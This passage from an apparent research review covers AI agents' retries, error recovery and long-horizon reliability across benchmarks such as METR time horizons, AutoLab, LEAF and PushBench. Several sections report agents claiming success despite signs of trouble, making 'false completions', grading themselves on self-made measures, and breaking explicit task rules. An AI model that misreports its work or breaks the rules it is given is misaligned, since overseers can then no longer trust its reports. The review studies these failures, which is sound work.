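| Model | Retried immediately | Retried eventually | Sessions with all five tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.8% | 78.7% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 58.6% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.9% | 18.7% | 85% |
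| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 0% |

A high retry rate does not predict success, since a model first has to work out what the tools do. Gemini 3.5 Flash rarely retried and still completed most sessions, while GPT-5.4 retried far more often and almost always failed. GPT-OSS 20B solved nothing even without timeouts, so its low retry rate cannot be the main reason for its failure.

Readiness to retry may also hurt performance when the faults are real. With name changes alone, Claude Sonnet 5 called tools by names that no longer worked 2.3 times per task. When the researchers combined name changes with random timeouts and a limit of ten actions for parts of some tasks, this rose to 5.3. Its immediate retry rate also rose, to 83.5%, and it completed none of its 20 sessions. Gemini 3.5 Flash made 1.3 such calls per task and completed five sessions. The action limit also made the combined condition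 harder, so the retries may explain only part of the difference.

The name changes also show whether agents use the information in a failed call. Suppose the tool that reads files used to be called A, and calling A now runs a network test that the agent knows as B. The network test has moved from B to A, so some other tool must now be at B, and B is the next name to try. Because the tools exchange names in a ring of seven, following this chain finds the missing tool with at most six extra calls. This should take an average of 4.25 extra actions per task, but Gemini 3.1 Pro used 23.7 and Claude Sonnet 5 used 31.9. They tried the next name in the chain about as often as they would have by choosing at random (11.0% against 10.8% for Gemini, 14.1% against 10.6% for Claude). The 4.25 average is for an agent that has identified every tool before the first change, and both models had identified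 only 21 or 22 by then. Even so, they usually solved the tasks by searching widely and gained little from the information in each wrong result.

### One session for many tasks

An agent's history can affect its work even when that history comes from other tasks. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) had agents solve up to 40 tasks in one session, keeping the conversation and the agents' own files from one task to the next. They compared the results with separate runs of the same tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software problems, each model worked through the tasks three times.

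| Model | Average success, separate runs | Average success, one session | Solved all three times, separate runs | Solved all three times, one session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 53.8% | 53.6% | 44.5% | 36.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.0% | 50.2% | 44.0% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 50.4% | 44.3% | 41.2% | 30.5% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 kept their average scores but became less consistent. An agent that solves one of two tasks in all three runs and the other in none averages 50%. If it instead solves the first task twice and the second once, its average is still 50%, but the share of tasks it solves every time falls from 50% to zero. Consistency fell in eight of the nine combinations of model and test set, although the published consistency figures have no margins of error.

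In long sessions, the agents also wrote 20% to 60% fewer tokens and reused what they had learned, including their mistakes. One agent's script for fetching a user's contacts stopped after 130 records, but the error went unnoticed and later tasks relied on the same script. Runs with fixed limits of this kind succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had fetched everything, though the tasks in the two groups may have differed in other ways.

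### Clearing, summarizing or annotating the history

*Why Retrying Fails* (Yang) recommends clearing the context before a retry, and the results of Recovery-Bench also suggest this. A recent robotics benchmark, *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), suggests the opposite. It gives agents control of a simulated robot arm in 40 tasks designed so that the obvious approach fails for a hidden reason. In one task, a thin card lies flat on a board and the gripper cannot pinch it from above. GPT-6 Astra failed at first, but on its next attempt it slid the card to the edge of the board and gripped the overhanging part.

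GPT-6 Astra solved 50.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and 86.7% within three attempts, while Claude Opus 5.5 went from 47.5% to 82.5%. Agents that kept their history did consistently better than fresh agents that retried without it. Agents also often repaired their own errors within an attempt, as they did in 87% of GPT-6 Astra's first-attempt successes and 68% of Opus 5.5's. But they rarely restored all the progress that a later action had undone, and they often explained away small signs of trouble and reported success.

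Several differences could explain why history helped here and hurt in Recovery-Bench. The models here are more than a year newer, and the history was the agent's own rather than a weaker model's. Above all, a failed attempt in *LEAF* reveals something the agent could not have known beforehand, and the designers chose the tasks for that reason. No experiment has separated these explanations. Failures on new research problems are often informative in the same way, so clearing the whole history there would often discard useful information.

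Going back only part of the way reduces that drawback. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) restarted one agent, EvoCUA-32B, on desktop computer tasks it had failed, either from the beginning or from a later point in the failed run, such as the step before its first error. Every later starting point did better than a full restart, even one picked at random from the earlier steps, though the advantage shrank as the number of retries grew. The researchers restored the earlier states themselves, which is often impossible on a live website. Agents rarely tried to undo their own errors without prompting, but their success at undoing them rose more than tenfold when a separate recovery step gave them an earlier state to return to.

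A summary is another compromise, and the evidence for it is mixed. In *ContinuityBench*, agents did better with a summary alone than with a summary and the full list of actions in 11 of 18 settings. If the two worked equally well, the summary alone would win at least 11 settings by chance about a quarter of the time. When Froger and colleagues enlarged the context so that agents could keep almost the whole session, all three models solved fewer software problems, and DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 15.1 points lower than in separate runs. When they shrank the context on a set of assistant tasks and forced frequent summaries, even separate runs lost 2 to 12 points.

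Annotation keeps the lesson of a failure and drops the rest, as the short descriptions in Gumaan's experiment do. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a more elaborate version that restores the context and files together to an earlier point and adds a note about the abandoned attempt. Notes can help a capable model. In the hardest condition of *ScrambleToolBench*, a structured memory raised the number of sessions that Gemini 3.1 Pro completed from 4 to 10 out of 20. But notes can also preserve mistakes. With the same kind of memory, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made slightly more calls to outdated tool names when the names changed.

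Developers can also train a model to work from a history full of failed tasks. Froger and colleagues gave a 30-billion-parameter model long session histories in which only about a quarter of the earlier tasks had succeeded, and rewarded it for solving the next six. The training used only assistant tasks, but the improvement carried over to software. Before training, the model scored 20.2 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro in one long session than in separate runs. Training reduced that gap to 6.0 points. Training on the same tasks one at a time from a clean start left a gap of 21.9 points, but when one of the long histories preceded each task in training, the gap was 6.3 points. Practice with imperfect histories therefore accounted for nearly all of the improvement.

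## Task length and failure rates: do agents recover as they go?

The longer a task is, the more chances an agent has to go wrong. Yann LeCun is the best-known proponent of an argument based on this fact. If each step goes wrong with probability e, and a single wrong step ruins the run, then a run of n steps succeeds with probability (1 − e)^n. With e = 1%, an agent completes 37% of 100-step runs and almost no 1,000-step runs.

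The formula leaves out repair. If the agent repairs a share r of its errors before they do lasting harm, the probability of success becomes

(1 − e(1 − r))^n.

If an agent makes errors on 1% of steps (e = 1%) and repairs nine in ten of them, it completes about 90% of 100-step runs. The argument therefore depends on the recovery rate, which must be higher for longer runs. To succeed half the time, the agent must repair 31% of its errors in runs of 100 steps, 93% in runs of 1,000 steps and 99.3% in runs of 10,000 steps.

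Researchers seldom measure r directly. Most of the evidence comes from the way success rates fall as tasks get longer.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task an agent can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and related fields. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. One of the longer tasks, making a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster, takes about eight hours.

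Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks. The length t of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded (an average that gives less weight to unusually slow attempts). Each AI agent then attempted each task about eight times, and every run counted as a success or a failure. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve,

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

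Equivalently, the odds of success are (h/t)^β, where h and β are fitted to the data. When the task length t equals h, the odds are even, so h is the 50% time horizon. The exponent β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the agent has odds of 2 to 1 on a one-hour task (67%) and 1 to 2 on a four-hour task (33%).

The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. It doubled about every seven months over the whole period. The horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter than those for 50%.

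A time horizon measures task length by how long the task takes a person. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. According to the same page, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because they are easy to divide among many workers. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, which takes persistence and self-correction because each repair exposes a new problem and the worker has to remember what has already failed. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that the horizon counts any recovery the agent makes during a run, but combines it with everything else that affects success.

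The human times also reflect some selection, because the average excludes people who failed. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler accounted for failed human attempts, which raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon estimate.

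### How failed runs ended

Kwa and colleagues also read the records of 63 randomly chosen failed runs and assigned each failure a main cause. About half the runs came from a GPT-4 model from November 2023 and half from o1, an early reasoning model.

| Main cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoning the task prematurely | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
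| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

Perseveration fell from 39% of GPT-4's failures to 6% of o1's, while premature stopping rose from 26% to 50%. This is stronger evidence that o1 repeats itself less than that it gives up more readily. Each failure has only one label, so when one cause nearly disappears, the combined share of the others must rise. Excluding the runs that failed through repetition, premature stopping accounts for 8 of GPT-4's 19 failures (42%) and 16 of o1's 30 (53%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

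The shares also cover only failed runs, so premature stopping became more common per run only if o1 failed more than about half as often as GPT-4 on the tasks concerned. o1 also solved more tasks, so its failures came from harder ones, as Kwa and colleagues note. An agent may have better reasons to give up on those. Even so, half of o1's sampled failures were runs it abandoned too early, which suggests that it could have done a good deal better by continuing.

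### A constant chance of failure

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for how agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. He assumed a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with minutes measured in human working time.

The success curve follows from the compounding formula. Let the hazard rate be λ and divide a task of length t into n equal stretches. The chance of failing in one stretch is about λt/n, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − λt/n)^n. As the stretches become shorter, this approaches

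S(t) = exp(−λt).

The chance of success falls to one half at T = (ln 2)/λ, which gives S(t) = 2^(−t/T). The 50% horizon T is therefore a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

The model also predicts horizons at other success rates. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 32%, of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon should be about one seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered close enough to the prediction given the noise in the data.

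Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks, where failing any one means failing the task, and that agents are "not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes". The second inference is weak because an agent that repairs a fixed share of its errors still has a constant hazard, only a lower one, so the curve has the same shape. This measure can't distinguish an agent that repairs 90% of its errors from one that makes a tenth as many but repairs none.

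Human success rates fell more slowly than the constant-hazard model predicts. People succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so the model predicts they would succeed on 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks. He also noted that the human curve combines people of different ability, which would flatten it even if nobody recovered from failed subtasks.

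### A falling hazard

Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data in January 2026 with a Weibull distribution, a standard model that lets the hazard rise or fall. It adds a shape parameter k to the constant-hazard curve:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k).

The hazard is proportional to t^(k − 1). It stays constant if k = 1, rises if k is greater and falls if k is smaller. Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every AI model, near 0.6 for most of them, and about 0.37 for humans. At k = 0.6, the hazard ten hours into a task is 40% of what it was after one hour.

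The following February, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted the result and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate. He was convinced because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have settled the question, since adding a parameter never makes a fit worse.

The difference matters most for tasks much longer or shorter than the horizon. The table shows predicted success rates for an agent or person with a 50% horizon of 10 hours.

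| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical AI agent (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 100 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

A falling hazard therefore raises the agent's success rate on very long tasks but lowers it on short ones. The task length that the agent completes 99% of the time drops from about nine minutes under a constant hazard to about half a minute with k = 0.6.

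Neither estimate of the 99% horizon is reliable. METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but its 99% horizon is about 20 times as long. The two models are closer in the middle of the range, where there are more data. The 50% horizon should be 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon under a constant hazard, and 6.6 times as long under a Weibull curve with k = 0.6. Kwa and colleagues measured a ratio of four to six.

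Ord also noticed that k had barely changed as models improved. Newer models had a lower hazard at every length, but their hazard fell with length in much the same way as before. This would mean that years of progress had hardly improved models' ability to recover if k measured that ability, but it may measure something else.

### Recovery or a mixture of tasks?

The data show whether each run succeeded and how long the task takes a person. The curves compare tasks of different lengths, so nobody observed the hazard falling during a run. A 20-hour task differs from a 10-hour task in more than length, and the selection effect alone can therefore make the fitted hazard fall, even if agents never recover from mistakes.

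A mix of easy and hard tasks can make the hazard appear to fall in the overall results, even if the agent never gets better as it goes. Suppose half of the tasks of every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 20 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of two hours. The hazard is constant within each kind. At eight hours, the agent completes 76% of the easy tasks and 6% of the hard ones, or 41% overall. If the overall hazard were constant, the agent would complete 17% of 16-hour tasks (41% squared). It actually completes 29%, because it still completes most of the easy ones. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

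METR's data contain this kind of mixture. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With an even chance on every task and six runs per task, the number METR now uses, it would have succeeded every time or failed every time on only about 3% of tasks.

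Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimated how hard each of 228 tasks was for 26 AI models and compared this with how long the task takes people. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between two and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Extra human minutes in this range add almost no risk of failure for an AI, so the fitted hazard falls whether or not the agent recovers from errors.

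A better test is to track the error rate within a single long run in which every step is equally hard, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* did. Earlier errors made models without reasoning more likely to err later, while Qwen3's accuracy in reasoning mode was still fairly stable at turn 100. In neither case did the chance of an error fall as the run went on. But the steps required no planning or discovery, so the experiment is a poor guide to long research tasks, where an agent may learn as it works and make later steps easier.

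A falling hazard across tasks is therefore poor evidence of recovery, and the gap between k = 0.6 and k = 0.37 is poor evidence that people recover better than agents, because mixtures of different failure rates could produce both.

### Decay curves and meltdowns

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, came to a more pessimistic conclusion about long tasks. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, divided equally among four lengths. Ten open models attempted each task three times with a standard harness and three times with one that added a notebook. Their "reliability decay curve" plots success against task length. With the standard harness, the average success rates on a single attempt were as follows:

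| Human time | Average success |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% |
| 2 hours or more | 52.1% |

The type of work mattered as much as its length. Khanal and colleagues also scored tasks from 0 to 1, with partial credit for completed subtasks. In software engineering, the score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need four to eight tool calls, while a software task that takes a person just as long needs 15 to 25. Errors compound with the number of steps an agent takes, and the time a person needs can be a poor measure of that number.

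Khanal and colleagues argue that success fell faster than the compounding formula predicts because an agent that has made one error tends to persist in it. In one of their two examples, Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of the shortest tasks. If tasks in the third group had four times as many steps, the formula would predict a success rate of 0.758^4, or 33%, but the actual rate was 22.2%. In the other, the predicted rate for Mistral Nemo in the second group, at twice as many steps, was 28.6%, but the actual rate was only 12.1%.

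Applying the same rule to all ten models changes the result. Six do fall below the prediction in the second group, but eight are above it in the third. Success therefore fell quickly at first and then more slowly than the formula predicts. This looks more like the falling hazard in METR's data, and its cause is just as uncertain.

The researchers also point out that more runs failed before completing even the first subtask when tasks were longer. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share rose from 1% to 25%. They see this as a sign that errors reinforce each other. But an agent that fails at the first subtask has had little time to accumulate errors, so the longer tasks may simply have been harder from the start.

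Their other measure, the *meltdown onset point*, is meant to detect when an agent stops working coherently. It uses the entropy of the agent's last five tool calls,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of those calls that went to tool i. Entropy is zero when all five calls use the same tool and rises as the agent spreads its calls over more tools. A meltdown begins at the first step where H exceeds 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five steps earlier.

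DeepSeek V3 had the highest meltdown rate on the longest tasks, at 19%, followed by MiniMax M2.5 at 13%. The other eight models had rates between 0% and 4%. Yet DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 also had the two highest partial-credit scores on those tasks. Khanal and colleagues call this a paradox and suggest that stronger models try more ambitious strategies, which sometimes end in meltdowns.

A simpler explanation is that the measure, as defined, detects variety in tool use, which is close to the opposite of perseveration. Three tools can produce at most 1.585 bits of entropy, so an agent crosses the threshold only if it uses at least four different tools in the window. An agent that searches the web, opens a page, writes a file and runs it would qualify even if it is making excellent progress, while an agent that keeps repeating the same failed call has an entropy of zero and never qualifies.

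The harness saved money by ending any run that made the same call with the same inputs three times within six steps. This rule removed most of the perseveration, but it also gave those runs no chance to recover, so the decay curve cannot show whether the models would have escaped from their loops. On the longer tasks, the notebook lowered the scores of six models and made no clear difference to the other four.

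### Horizons of many hours

By early 2026, METR's original tasks were no longer hard enough to measure the strongest agents well. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that a few weeks later Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this set.

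On November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update of METR's measurements. It adds tasks that take people far longer than the original ones, and others that are more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, and gains continue on tasks with checkable answers.

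An agent with a time horizon of many hours can leave very few serious errors unrepaired. If it takes 1,000 actions on a task and succeeds half the time, the compounding formula implies that no more than about 0.07% of its actions lead to a fatal error that it fails to repair. The prediction that long runs must fail is therefore much less convincing for software tasks with clear tests, where the best agents either make very few serious errors or repair nearly all of them.

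The time horizon doesn't show whether agents are making fewer mistakes or recovering from more of them. METR observes that agents often write code in one go where a person would work by trial and error, so some of the progress probably comes from making fewer mistakes. In the robot-arm experiments in *LEAF*, most of GPT-6 Astra's successful first attempts included a corrected error, which suggests that repair matters too. The horizon also reveals very little about persistence after failure. A run counts as a failure whether the agent abandons it after 20 actions or tries sensible ideas until the budget runs out, and a success counts the same whether it came from a lucky first guess or the fortieth idea.

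Agents still do worse on work that requires judgement and provides no quick feedback. Newsroom America reports that in one of the new tasks, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Performance on such tasks affects whether agents can speed up AI research, which METR examined separately in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

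Kwa and colleagues had seen a similar weakness in 2025, when agents struggled in settings without clear feedback loops. An agent can discover within seconds that its program is faulty by running the tests, but if it designs a useless evaluation, it gets no error message and has to notice the problem itself, as in the tests of intrinsic self-correction. METR's results do not show whether agents fail to notice a bad design or cannot think of a better one. Training may contribute to both problems, because reinforcement learning is easiest to apply where a computer can check the answer and much harder for decisions such as which research direction to pursue.

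## AutoLab: do agents that keep trying do better?

*AUTOLAB* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, June 2026) is a benchmark that gives agents hours to improve a piece of code. Unlike a time horizon, it awards partial credit. Its 36 tasks come from problems that engineers and researchers had met in their own work, and each starts from code that works but is deliberately slow or weak. Fifteen tasks involve speeding up system software, such as sorting or encryption. Ten are puzzles, seven involve training or running AI models, and four involve speeding up code for graphics processors.

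The agent may edit, run and time the code as often as it likes within a budget of 2 to 12 hours. Hidden tests then check the final version. Xu and colleagues ran each of 17 models three times on every task, using the same harness, Terminus 2.

On tasks about speed, the score is

s = ½ · log(m_B/m) / log(m_B/m_R),

where m is the running time of the agent's program, m_B that of the starting code and m_R that of an expert's solution, which the agent never sees. Scores below 0 count as 0 and scores above 1 as 1. Matching the expert earns 0.5. (Most tasks that measure something else, such as accuracy, use a linear scale on which matching the expert earns 1.)

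In one task, the agent must speed up attention, the operation a language model uses to relate each word to the others. The starting code takes 750 milliseconds and the expert's takes 100. A program that takes 18 milliseconds scores ½ · log(41.7)/log(7.5), or 0.93, while one that takes 80 milliseconds scores 0.56. Both save most of the original time (98% and 89%), but because the score is logarithmic, halving the time adds as much to it late in a run as early on, which makes AutoLab a favourable setting for agents that keep going.

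### Long runs, short runs and empty runs

Claude Opus 4.6 came first with an average score of 0.68, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.50. GPT-5.4 (0.36) and Grok 4.20 (0.35) scored lower than several open models. Xu and colleagues attribute this mainly to GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 stopping early.

The models' best runs on the attention task differed. Claude Opus 4.6 measured and revised its program 44 times in about 40 minutes and cut its running time from 750 to 18 milliseconds. Kimi K2.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5 reached 50 to 80 milliseconds and then stopped improving. Grok 4.20 ran the timing script once and quit. Qwen 3.6 Plus found a fast version but threw it away because it wrongly decided the version broke the rules.

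The 11 main models scored zero in 302 of their 1,188 runs, and the researchers read the records of all of these. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Hunyuan 3 and Qwen 3.6 Plus often ran out of time without submitting anything. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 often submitted after very little exploration. A few runs failed because the agent broke an explicit rule, for instance by calling a banned function.

The review does not count premature stops separately, because it groups agents that gave up early with agents that submitted wrong or inadequate solutions. Running out of time does not always indicate persistence. On one puzzle, all three runs of Kimi K2.6 used up the two-hour budget in 2 to 11 steps, because the model spent nearly all of that time reasoning between actions.

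### Does persistence predict success?

Xu and colleagues conclude that persistence in measuring and revising predicts success better than the quality of the first attempt. In their results, models that took more steps and worked for longer tended to score higher. But success could also cause persistence, because an agent that keeps finding improvements has a reason to continue and one that has run out of ideas does not. The researchers also report no separate score for first attempts, which they would need to compare the two predictors. And Gemini 3.1 Pro came second despite taking a median of only 12 steps per run, compared with 57 for Claude Opus 4.6.

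Later results weaken the correlation further. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on the same 36 tasks in June and July 2026, using Claude Code as the harness. *Long-Horizon Scaling* analyses how 665 runs by these models ended. The table combines the two sets of results for four of the models.

| Model | Runs ended by the agent | Median share of budget used | Average score |
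|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 64% | 0.739 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 21% | 0.663 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 21% | 0.652 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 51% | 99% | 0.572 |

LongCat-2.0 typically worked almost to the deadline and still scored lower than two models that used a fifth of the time they were allowed. The number of revisions also predicts little about scores here. GPT-5.5 produced about ten scored versions per run and Gemini 3.1 Pro between two and three, yet their average scores were nearly equal.

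Comparing runs of the same model on the same task is more informative, since ability and difficulty are then the same. Whenever an agent stopped early, *Long-Horizon Scaling* looked for another run of that model on that task that had a similar score at that moment and was still working. By the deadline, the runs that continued had gained an average of 4.8 points out of 100 (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 7.7). On FrontierSWE, a set of software tasks with a 20-hour limit, the runs that continued gained 7.2 points.

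Continuing therefore seems to improve a model's score, though the agents chose whether to continue, and those that did may already have had a promising idea. The gain is also small compared with the 17-point gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and LongCat-2.0, which suggests that differences in ability matter more than persistence.

### Why agents stop

In two thirds of the AutoLab runs in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, the agent ended the run itself, and in half of those runs it stopped before using 32% of its budget. Agents tended to stop just after submitting a version of their work, whether or not it had improved their score. The last version before a stop was a new best only 26% of the time, compared with 47% for other versions from the same runs. The score at that point also didn't predict whether the agent would stop.

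Time played little part in these decisions. In 87% of the stops, the agent claimed in its final message that the work was complete, and in 3% it mentioned time. Agents checked the clock in only 10% of all runs. The agents that stopped evidently treated the task as work to hand in, although they had been instructed to reach the best result they could within the budget.

An agent can also stop because it has misjudged its own work. In an example from *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B had 12 hours to improve a method for combining three-dimensional scans. It designed its own measure of quality, scored well on it, and stopped after 12 minutes. A version of the model with extra training on agent tasks revised both the method and the measure, and finished with a 27% higher score on the hidden test.

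### The harness experiment

Xu and colleagues came closer to an experiment on persistence when they changed the harness and kept the models the same. They ran four models on 25 tasks that needed no graphics processor, using a modified version of mini-swe-agent, a simple programming harness. Models had tended to submit too early in the original version, so the researchers wrote a new prompt telling the agent to measure every change, undo changes that made things worse, and keep optimising ("DO NOT submit at first pass"). The table gives average scores, calculated in part from the published task results.

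| Model | Default harness | Modified harness |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 0.36 | 0.56 |

Three models improved, but the instruction to persist may not be the reason. The prompt also gave useful advice about method, and the two harnesses differ in other ways. A fair test would compare the same harness with and without the instruction, but the researchers report no such comparison. Computing use also varied. A run of Kimi K2.6 cost $2.05 in the modified harness and $0.40 in pi-mono, a third harness where it scored only 0.21.

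Xu and colleagues suggest that repeated trial and error helps weaker models most, because a stronger model can find a good solution in one pass. The results fit this only loosely. Kimi K2.6 had the highest score of the four in the default harness, yet it gained as much as DeepSeek V4 Flash. GPT-5.4 did best in pi-mono, at 0.50, so the modified harness may have suited it less.

The experiment shows that a model's persistence and score depend heavily on its harness, the software around it. In another example, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.50 in the original study and 0.652 when Li and colleagues ran it in Claude Code with instructions to save each version and keep a journal. That increase equals most of the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 in the original ranking. The finding that GPT-5.4 gives up early therefore describes GPT-5.4 in a particular harness.

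### Telling an agent to continue

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested forced continuation more directly, and it helped little. The benchmark has 327 tasks about an online shop, such as finding the payment account behind a returned order. Within 100 turns, an agent has to search among 1,665 tools and chain at least five of them, each supplying information that the next one needs.

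In the harder version, the researchers disable some of the necessary tools but always leave at least one route to the answer. GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of the tasks when every tool worked, about 30% when very few routes remained, and 11.4% when only the longest route remained.

The prompt states that every task has a solution, yet GPT-5.4 ended 77.3% of its failed runs, excluding formatting failures, by saying that it could not find the answer. Liu and colleagues tested whether agents were stopping too early. Whenever an agent in the harder version tried to finish with a wrong answer, they told it to keep exploring, up to five times per run. Most models gained less than five percentage points, even though the message gave agents some help by appearing only when their answer was wrong.

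The records of failed runs suggest why it helped so little. In over 70% of the failures of both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent made some progress, took a wrong turn and never made progress again. In failed runs, the agent had already found a tool that would have moved it forward before 78% of its unhelpful tool calls. The agents had the right option in their context, and more turns did not help them choose it.

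Gemini 3.5 Flash shows the same weakness, even though it kept searching until the end in 90.8% of its failures. It averaged 58 turns per task but solved about as many tasks as GPT-5.4, which averaged 23.

The type of fault also mattered. Some disabled tools returned an error message, while others returned a wrong value without warning, such as "tuna" as the status of a refund. Agents never passed an error message to another tool, but they passed on 42.2% of the wrong values. An agent that has built on a false value needs to go back and find it, and an instruction to continue exploring doesn't indicate where to look.

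### PushBench: keeping count

Some tasks need persistence but very little ingenuity. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduced PushBench, in which an agent must collect a set number of items. In the main version, it must find and submit 10, 25, 50 or 100 files from a Python project that match a description. A checker accepts or rejects each one, and the agent succeeds only if it reaches the target with distinct, valid files.

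The benchmark separates several ways of falling short. Claiming to have finished below the target is a *false completion*. Ending the run or asking the user for help below the target, without such a claim, is premature stopping. Submitting an item twice is a duplicate. Cai and colleagues compared three versions of the harness on 36 tasks:

- an ordinary harness
- one that refuses to let the agent stop below the target
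- one that also keeps track of progress

The third harness removes duplicates, moves a repeated search to the next page of results, and keeps a list of files the agent has seen but not yet submitted. The table gives success rates in the simpler of the two software frameworks used.

| Model | Ordinary | Stops blocked | Progress tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3% | 8% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31% | 33% | 72% |
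| GPT-5.4 | 31% | 47% | 69% |

Blocking early stops helped GPT-5.4 noticeably here, but much less in the other framework, where it stopped early in 58% of its runs. Blocking those stops raised its successes only from 6 to 8 out of 36. Many of the agents used the extra time to repeat themselves. In the ordinary harness, 88% of GPT-4.1 mini's submissions were duplicates.

Tracking progress eliminated duplicates and made the weakest model as successful as the strongest, which suggests that much of the success came from the harness. In a separate test with GPT-4.1, Cai and colleagues added the parts one at a time. Removing duplicates alone did no better than blocking stops. Adding a memory of search pages brought success to 44%, and adding the list of unsubmitted files brought it to 72%. About two thirds of the total gain over the ordinary harness therefore came from software that turned files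 the agent had already seen into submissions. This helps finish the task but is little evidence of the model's own persistence.

A strong model can do much of this bookkeeping itself if it has somewhere to write. With a general-purpose memory and no other help, GPT-5.4 also reached 72%, while GPT-4.1 mini reached at most 6%. Telling agents to keep track was less useful. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 each completed seven of nine tasks with a target of 50 and three of nine with a target of 100, and a prompt to keep a checklist of accepted items, duplicates and the number remaining did not change these totals.

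PushBench has a second set of tasks, in which the agent makes small checks and repairs to data. Tracking progress raised success on these tasks from zero to between 25% and 50%, but the zeros are hard to interpret. Without tracking, GPT-5.4 did not complete any units of work in 96 runs, although the researchers had deliberately chosen easy ones. It probably had trouble with the interface rather than with persistence.

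### When another attempt is worth making

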